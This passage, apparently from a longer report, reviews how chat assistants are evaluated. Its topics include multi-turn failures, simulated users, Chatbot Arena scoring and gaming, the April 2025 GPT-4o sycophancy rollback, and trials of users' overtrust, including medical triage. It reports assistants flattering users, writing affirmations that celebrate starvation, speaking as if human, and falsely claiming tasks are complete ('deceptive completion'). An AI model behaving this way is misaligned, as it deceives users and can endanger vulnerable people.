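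Chen and colleagues supplied no final answers from a stronger model, so the ability must already have been present. Their result is good evidence that post-training can repair the fault with few resources, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about what caused the fault, since training could repair it whatever the cause. The training also combined new data with a new objective. The largest single gain came from training the model on its own replies, and plain demonstrations would have achieved much less.

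In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the problem is how conversations reach the model, as a flat history with no sign of which messages matter. They scored each user message for relevance, added the scores and labels to the final prompt, and improved results for three older models on all three tasks they tried. But in their worked example, the method labels the user's actual question, about the percentage of students in a hip-hop class, "uncertain", so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Some of it may come from repetition, since repeating the user's messages without scores also helped in tests by Laban and colleagues.

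### Simulated users

Most of these tests used a language model as the user, which lets researchers run hundreds of thousands of conversations and give every assistant the same tasks many times. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000. They checked several hundred by hand and found that the simulator or the scoring system made errors in fewer than 5%, and that these errors put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

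A simulated user can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a person. The one in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* always stated its aim first, never changed it and eventually revealed all the necessary information. Real users misunderstand terms, give up or ask for something impossible, so the researchers think the true loss of performance is probably larger. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that the scoring favoured the multi-turn condition, because the assistant could make several attempts and received credit for the best.

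Other features made the test harder than ordinary use. Few people reveal exactly one detail per message. But when the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two, so splitting them into many pieces doesn't explain the result. The simulator also moved on to the next detail after a wrong answer, while a real user told three hours for the snowballs might object at once.

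The quality of simulated messages also varies. In a separate check by Gholami and colleagues, an automatic reviewer found faults in 43% of 1,272 simulated user messages, such as repeating an earlier question or ignoring what the assistant had said. Rewriting the messages removed about two fifths of the faults that a fixed set of rules could detect, and human judges preferred the rewritten message in 63% of 120 comparisons.

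Another problem is that a model trained against a simulator may learn the simulator's habits. Chen and colleagues tested the trained Llama 3.1 8B with a user who stated false values and corrected them later, and it stayed about as accurate as with a cooperative user. They describe this test as preliminary, and it covers only one kind of difficult user.

Tests that use records of real conversations avoid invented users, but the user's next message is already fixed, so a better reply cannot change where the conversation goes, as it could with live users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models write replies at each point in real people's conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the replies for faults such as flattery and speaking as if human. The best model, Grok 4.7, failed 20.1% of the checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages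 but fell to 11th and 14th in longer conversations, where they flattered users and spoke as if human far more often. The test doesn't measure whether a model solved the user's problem.

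## Failures recorded in deployed assistants

Real users bring assistants problems that testers didn't think to include. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 4 both did well on measures of what people like, then drew complaints within days of release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that Bloomberg reported. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

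OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated April 29, said the company had tried to improve ChatGPT's default personality but had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on May 2 discussed the training.

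An update to ChatGPT usually combines many small changes that OpenAI has tested separately. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what that signal was.

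A calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest shift in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the votes make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the honest answer's lead is

$$0.5\,(1-w) - 1.0\,w = 0.5 - 1.5\,w$$

Suppose also that the model flattered users in 20% of its answers before this training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective gives:

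| Weight on users' votes | Honest answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 13% |
| 40% | −0.10 | 40% |
| 50% | −0.25 | 75% |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Two adjustments that each moved the weight by ten points could look harmless when tested separately, but together raise flattery from 3% to 40%.

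### The checks before launch

OpenAI's automated tests, including its behavioural tests, generally gave good results. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had published experiments on it in 2023 and OpenAI had its own research on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

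OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal the new reward had trained the model to get, so a model that had learned to win votes by flattery would be expected to pass.

Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

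After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would announce small updates and list their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. Both accounts date from the week of the rollback, so they record what the company intended but not how well the changes worked.

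OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". To isolate the effect of the votes, it would have to train the same model with every change except the new reward, then compare the two versions. Only OpenAI has the data to do this, and neither account contains such a comparison. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI was uncertain whether it did so generally.

Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic answers, and it can't be inferred from the screenshots users posted. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 had received a disturbing reply, that would have been 50,000 people, more than enough to fill social media with screenshots, and social media would have looked much the same if half of all users had received one.

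### Free votes as a substitute for paid ratings

User votes are attractive because they cost almost nothing to collect. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users voted once a week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 votes a week. The same number of paid labels would cost $2.5 million at $5 each, the lower of Interconnects' estimates.

However, user votes and paid labels measure different things. A paid rater usually compares two answers under written guidelines, while a user sees one answer, votes immediately or not at all, and is often the person being flattered. Someone who asks about a business plan may give a thumbs-up to encouragement in April and learn in September that the plan was bad, but the April vote stays in the data. Collecting more votes would not remove a bias that users share, such as a preference for flattering answers.

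User votes can still be useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it discovered the problem with GPT-4o. A developer could send answers with a thumbs-down to paid raters, who would work out what was wrong, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. This would save money on finding bad answers, though the developer would still pay people to judge them. The GPT-4o episode is a warning against letting a reward based on votes offset a better signal when no separate test exists for the fault that reward encourages.

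### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) called the Maverick model an "industry-leading, general-purpose chat model" and credited its post-training. Meta used a small amount of instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a little DPO to balance intelligence with conversational ability. It also removed more than half of the instruction-tuning data as too easy, because it found that too much instruction tuning or DPO limited what the model could discover during reinforcement learning.

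Meta cited a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, the voting site also known as LMArena, as evidence of Maverick's quality. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", and Meta's post did not explain how that version differed from the one people could download.

Testers soon noticed that the standard, downloadable model behaved differently from the experimental version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The experimental version had ranked second, but it fell to fifth after a statistical correction for length and formatting. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

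The fall of 30 places may overstate the difference in score, since neighbouring models often differ only marginally, according to The Decoder. But it changes what a buyer could infer from the launch, because the score of 1417, though real, belonged to a model that the buyer could not download.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta told The Verge that it routinely experimented with different versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and attributed uneven quality to early technical problems at the services running the model. Such problems could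 explain poor answers elsewhere, but not why Meta advertised one version and released another.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remark supports the public record, but he may not have known this firsthand.

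### How the Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to the Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site calculates its ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, as reward models do, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

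$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

The site finds the scores $s$ that best fit all the recorded votes, adjusting for how often it shows each pair so that frequent pairs do not count for more. It can compare two models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents.

| Difference in score | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% |
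| 15 points | 52.2% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the general ranking with 1507 points, give or take 5, 凤凰网 reported. Claude Opus 4.6, which cost half as much per token, had 1505, give or take 4. With a two-point lead, Fable 5 would be expected to win 503 of every 1,000 contests between them. Because their ranges overlap, the two would share first place under the rule proposed by Chiang and colleagues, which ranks a model below another only if its whole range is lower. Every model in the top ten had at least 1492 points, so the leader would be expected to win about 52 of every 100 contests against the tenth.

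The score is therefore good evidence only of which answers the site's visitors prefer, on average, for the prompts they choose to enter. Whether the preferred answers are also correct is disputed. Chiang and colleagues reported that visitors' votes agreed well with those of experts. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells human ratings, so it gains if free ones look unreliable, but its examples include visitors choosing an answer containing a made-up line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

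The votes are also weak evidence about long conversations, because the average Arena conversation had only 1.3 turns by January 2024. Most visitors never got far enough to correct a detail or return to an earlier request. Opus 4.6, for example, almost topped the Arena but came near the bottom in *EUDAIMONIA*'s longer conversations.

### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the Arena's ranking favoured large companies. They examined about two million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the team began the study after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model less often than they expected.

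Their best-known finding concerns private testing. Meta had 27 anonymous variants on the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Companies did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could test many and release the favourite. If $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_N$ are the measured scores of $N$ equally good variants, the best of them will on average look better than any one variant really is:

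$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{s}_k]$$

Singh and colleagues tested this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the ranges for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two identical copies' scores gains four places from that noise.

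The two sides also disagree about how much luck can add to a score. Singh and colleagues' paper reports its simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. It put the real effect at about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

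A rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the average. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points above the average. Even that lead corresponds to an expected win rate of only 53% against an average copy. LMArena says that votes collected after the selection would remove the advantage.

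Choosing among variants that really differ matters more. A company with 27 versions can find the one whose tone, length and layout visitors like best, and new votes will confirm that they like it. The Decoder reported that LMArena's operators defended this, saying that if testing helps models satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Willison objected that the site encouraged companies to game the system and hid useful information by not publishing the other scores.

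LMArena ranked an experimental version of Llama 4 that differed from the one Meta released to the public. More votes would have made the experimental version's score more precise, but they would not have measured the public version. Weeks later, LMArena nevertheless said in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

### The Arena as a source of training data

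The Arena also gives developers free data for post-training. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, and it receives more prompts by adding private variants. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which models were instruction-tuned on the same number of examples, with different shares from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not measure performance with real voters. This objection is fair, but the difference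 between ArenaHard and the other tasks is still what one would expect if the data mainly taught the models to suit the Arena's audience.

A developer could use these prompts and votes in place of some of the data it would otherwise buy from raters. They carry the same risk as ChatGPT's thumbs-up votes. They also create another problem, because a company that trains on the Arena's data and then cites its Arena rank is being evaluated by the same public that supplied its training data.

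### Rules and new measures in 2026

The Arena has since tightened its rules. In 2025, LMArena began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stayed until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site marks any model tested before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. A company that offers a model early through the Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and the site removes the model if the two versions differ. Companies may still test several variants anonymously and receive the results in private.

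The site raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It describes itself as a neutral third party, but it sells detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback to companies that develop models. These companies have a commercial interest in the rankings it publishes.

At the same time, the Arena introduced a ranking for faults that a preference vote can miss: doing things the user didn't request, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task, which the Arena calls "deceptive completion". For example, an assistant asked to check 40 references might check only ten and report that all 40 are correct. That reply could easily win a vote against one that admits to checking only ten, because it is short, confident and what the user hoped to hear.

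In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Fable 5 had led the general ranking a month earlier, so the model that visitors liked best was not necessarily the most dependable. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences between models were. If the first model made false claims in 1% of tasks, the ninth could have made them in 2%, a difference users would barely notice, or in 20%, which would matter a great deal.

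## Studies of what users expect and how they fare

An error does less harm when the user expects it, because someone who knows that an assistant is bad at sums will check them, while someone who expects an expert may check nothing. Users start forming expectations before they know how accurate an assistant is. The assistant writes fluently, as competent people do, and its makers advertise it with phrases such as OpenAI's "expert-level intelligence". Users then generalize from the first few answers. Researchers have tested the effects of style and early successes, but the experiments described here did not vary the advertising, so its separate effect is unknown.

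### Voice assistants

The gap between what users expect and what assistants can do is older than ChatGPT. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana, voice assistants that set reminders, checked the weather and searched the web. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, such as by asking for jokes. The jokes drew people in but also suggested a social intelligence that the software didn't have. One woman was surprised that Siri misunderstood her requests when it had "nailed the jokes".

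Users with little technical knowledge expected the most at first and were the most frustrated later. They often blamed themselves when a task failed. Most people gave up on a task after two to six failures and then used the assistant only for simple jobs such as reminders. Users of Google Now, which had less of a personality, treated it as a search tool and had a more accurate idea of its abilities. The interviews covered 14 volunteers, most of them British men, so they can't establish how common any of this was.

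When Siri misheard a name or fell back on a web search, users could easily see that it had failed, and they lowered their expectations. A modern chat assistant can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so its users see much less evidence that they expect too much.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. The researchers showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with the model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to participants.

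One measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a person gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 50 are right. The calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.20$. In the experiment, people's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, the main reason was that people trusted the answers too much.

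The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about their own reliability, but little of it reached the reader through the explanations.

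In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a negligible difference. A developer that rewards thorough-looking answers may therefore raise users' trust without giving them a reason for it.

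The amount of overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found probably doesn't carry over to everyday use. They chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to more reliable answers would have looked overconfident on these questions. This affects the AUC results less, because they depend on the order of people's ratings, not their average level.

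### Generalizing from one answer to the next

Users can't test an assistant on everything, so they infer how it will perform from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of such inferences. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to.

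A small language model trained on the survey data predicted fairly well, from the text of two questions, whether people would change their estimates (AUC 0.81). It also predicted that people would do so more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

This way of generalizing can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees A's limits gives it 100 arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. The same user concludes that B is good at mathematics and gives it 100 problems of each of the three kinds. B gets 200 right but fails all 100 single-variable calculus problems.

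Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect. If a person believes with probability $b$ that an answer will be right, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the belief scores

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much it matters to distrust wrong answers. With $\alpha = 1$, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%, GPT-4 had the highest average score after rescaling, 0.569. With $\alpha = 99$, which suits a user who needs 99% certainty, it had the lowest, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had 0.392. The gap of 0.013 is small for a calculation based on 500 sampled pairs, and the beliefs in it were the small model's predictions. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence than the survey itself.

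### Wrong answers in place of no answer

People could more safely infer what models can do if models failed mainly on questions that look hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this is the case. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks, each in 15 wordings. They classified the responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and asked people to estimate how difficult the questions were.

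Difficulty predicted errors well, but no level of difficulty was low enough for the answers to be reliable. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard questions, and still made mistakes on easy ones. No LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly on any task, after adjusting the science scores for guessing. The nearest exception was GPT-4 on science questions of up to medium difficulty, where its answers were nearly reliable.

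Post-trained models answered more questions correctly than base models, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. The researchers measured this with the share of failures that were wrong answers, $i/(a+i)$, where $i$ is the number of wrong answers and $a$ the number of avoided questions. Suppose a base model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, for a share of 25%. If its post-trained version gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong, the share rises to 90%. A user who relies on every answer will make more than twice as many mistakes with the post-trained version.

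Much of the older models' avoidance was text that didn't amount to an answer, such as GPT-3's list of further requests in place of an explanation of the moon landing. This avoidance therefore doesn't show that the models could recognize their limits. Post-trained models more often avoided a question with some form of "I don't know," which is an improvement. But the older models' obvious nonsense also protected users, because nobody could mistake it for an answer.

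In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could see were hard. They were fairly reliable only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. The researchers suspect that post-training made the problem worse by penalizing hedged answers, which fits the experiments in which raters preferred assertive ones.

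Soon after the *Nature* study appeared, the researchers gathered dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common a fault is. The assistants of 2026 solve far harder problems than those models could, and some developers train them to admit ignorance, as Reflection did with Beam, so the study's error rates are out of date. Users may still find it hard to learn where a model errs, because people learn more from seeing a wrong answer than a right one, and a model that seldom errs shows them few wrong answers.

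### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant helped people make a decision, whereas the experiments above asked people to judge answers. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

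Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

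| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

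People with an assistant chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which puts that group's success rate at about 48% at most. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

The first three rows of the table show that, on average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone and about 69% in conversation with users, a drop of 26 points. The rate in users' final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

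Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the signs of a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned the vital fact that the headache came on suddenly. The model could have asked the first user about this, and the other symptoms were already alarming.

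The later loss occurred when users chose among the assistants' suggestions. The assistants mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two users explained their choice as if the assistant were a person, with one saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

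Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these results. The models generally passed medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, in some cases scoring over 80% where users scored under 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

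### Criticism and newer trials

In their public summary, the researchers claim that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. This goes further than the trial, which found no difference in the choice of action, the decision that matters most for a patient's safety. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than those for choosing an action, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

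The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and users. A response counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a person who listed one or two. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem.

Participants were reading about an illness they did not have. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that written cases are not enough to judge such tools, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and follow them through real episodes of illness. A person in pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to, so written cases could make an assistant look better or worse than it is.

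Testing a model on a finished description also skips the stage in which somebody turns vague discomfort into a usable account. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Doctors do much of their diagnostic work at this stage. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

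All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and evidence on their successors is mixed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if relatives or friends had played down the symptoms. By contrast, Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized all five emergencies in its test. Five cases are weak evidence, since an assistant that missed a third of emergencies would still get all five right 13% of the time. Both tests used written cases without real users.

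A larger trial suggests that assistants can do more of the history-taking themselves. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. Some participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with an ordinary chatbot, others with one of two agents that led them through fixed steps. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. In a survey straight after the conversation, participants who had used an agent were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. The survey did not measure how the appointment went.

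Google has also tried a history-taking chatbot on 98 real patients at one hospital. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), no conversation met the study's safety criteria for stopping it, but the supervising doctors stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. With a sample this small, the true rate of conversations that meet those criteria could be as high as about 3%. Nobody compared the chatbot with a doctor or nurse doing the same job.

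The gap between a model's knowledge and its users' results also appears outside medicine. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, but access to them made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which novices cannot get from a conversation.

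### Trust and attachment

Surveys suggest less alarming levels of trust in chatbots than the experiments do. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and only 12 had checked it against another source, both lower rates than for search engines or health websites. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that people were very willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis but intended to follow a doctor's advice more closely. Most of that evidence concerns intentions, which may not match what people do when they are ill.

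User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an assistant helped. After the Oxford trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had been worse at identifying conditions. A developer that surveyed only its own users would not have learned that they did worse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) suggests that assistants appeal to users partly because their explanations are conversational, coherent and tailored to the user, whereas search results are often fragmented and hard to evaluate.

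Users also come to expect a particular manner from an assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and within days OpenAI restored the old one for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and users protested again.

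The protesters' reaction shows that a more accurate model can still disappoint people who relied on the old one's tone, but they were a small, self-selected group, so it doesn't show what most users want. Some of them may have missed the warmth that OpenAI had to reduce after the April 2025 update. Luger and Sellen's most successful users had spent time learning what their assistant could do and how to phrase requests, and a change of model can also suddenly make such knowledge useless.

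### What might help

Stated uncertainty has the best experimental support. To simulate an assistant whose wording reflects its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Stated uncertainty is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert. Its usefulness also depends on the model having a good internal estimate of its uncertainty,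 which Zhou and colleagues note that RLHF can damage. They suggest training models to decline to answer more often in fields such as medicine.

A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes is less useful because it applies equally to every answer. If it lowered a user's confidence in every answer by ten points, it might correct overconfidence on average, but the user would be no better at choosing which answers to check.

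In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), Clive Flashman of the charity Patient Safety Learning argues for teaching the public to use AI tools. Some lessons would be easy to teach, such as putting all the details in one message and starting again if a conversation goes wrong. But the Oxford participants often didn't know which details mattered, and a short course can't give people a doctor's sense of what to mention. An assistant that asks whether a headache came on suddenly helps both trained and untrained users, so the structured agents on the Google Health App are a more promising approach.

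Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test assistants with real users before release. Such tests can be affordable. In their own study, they paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. That excludes the doctors' and researchers' time, but it is a small fraction of the $73,728 in chip time that Ai2 used to search for one learning rate.
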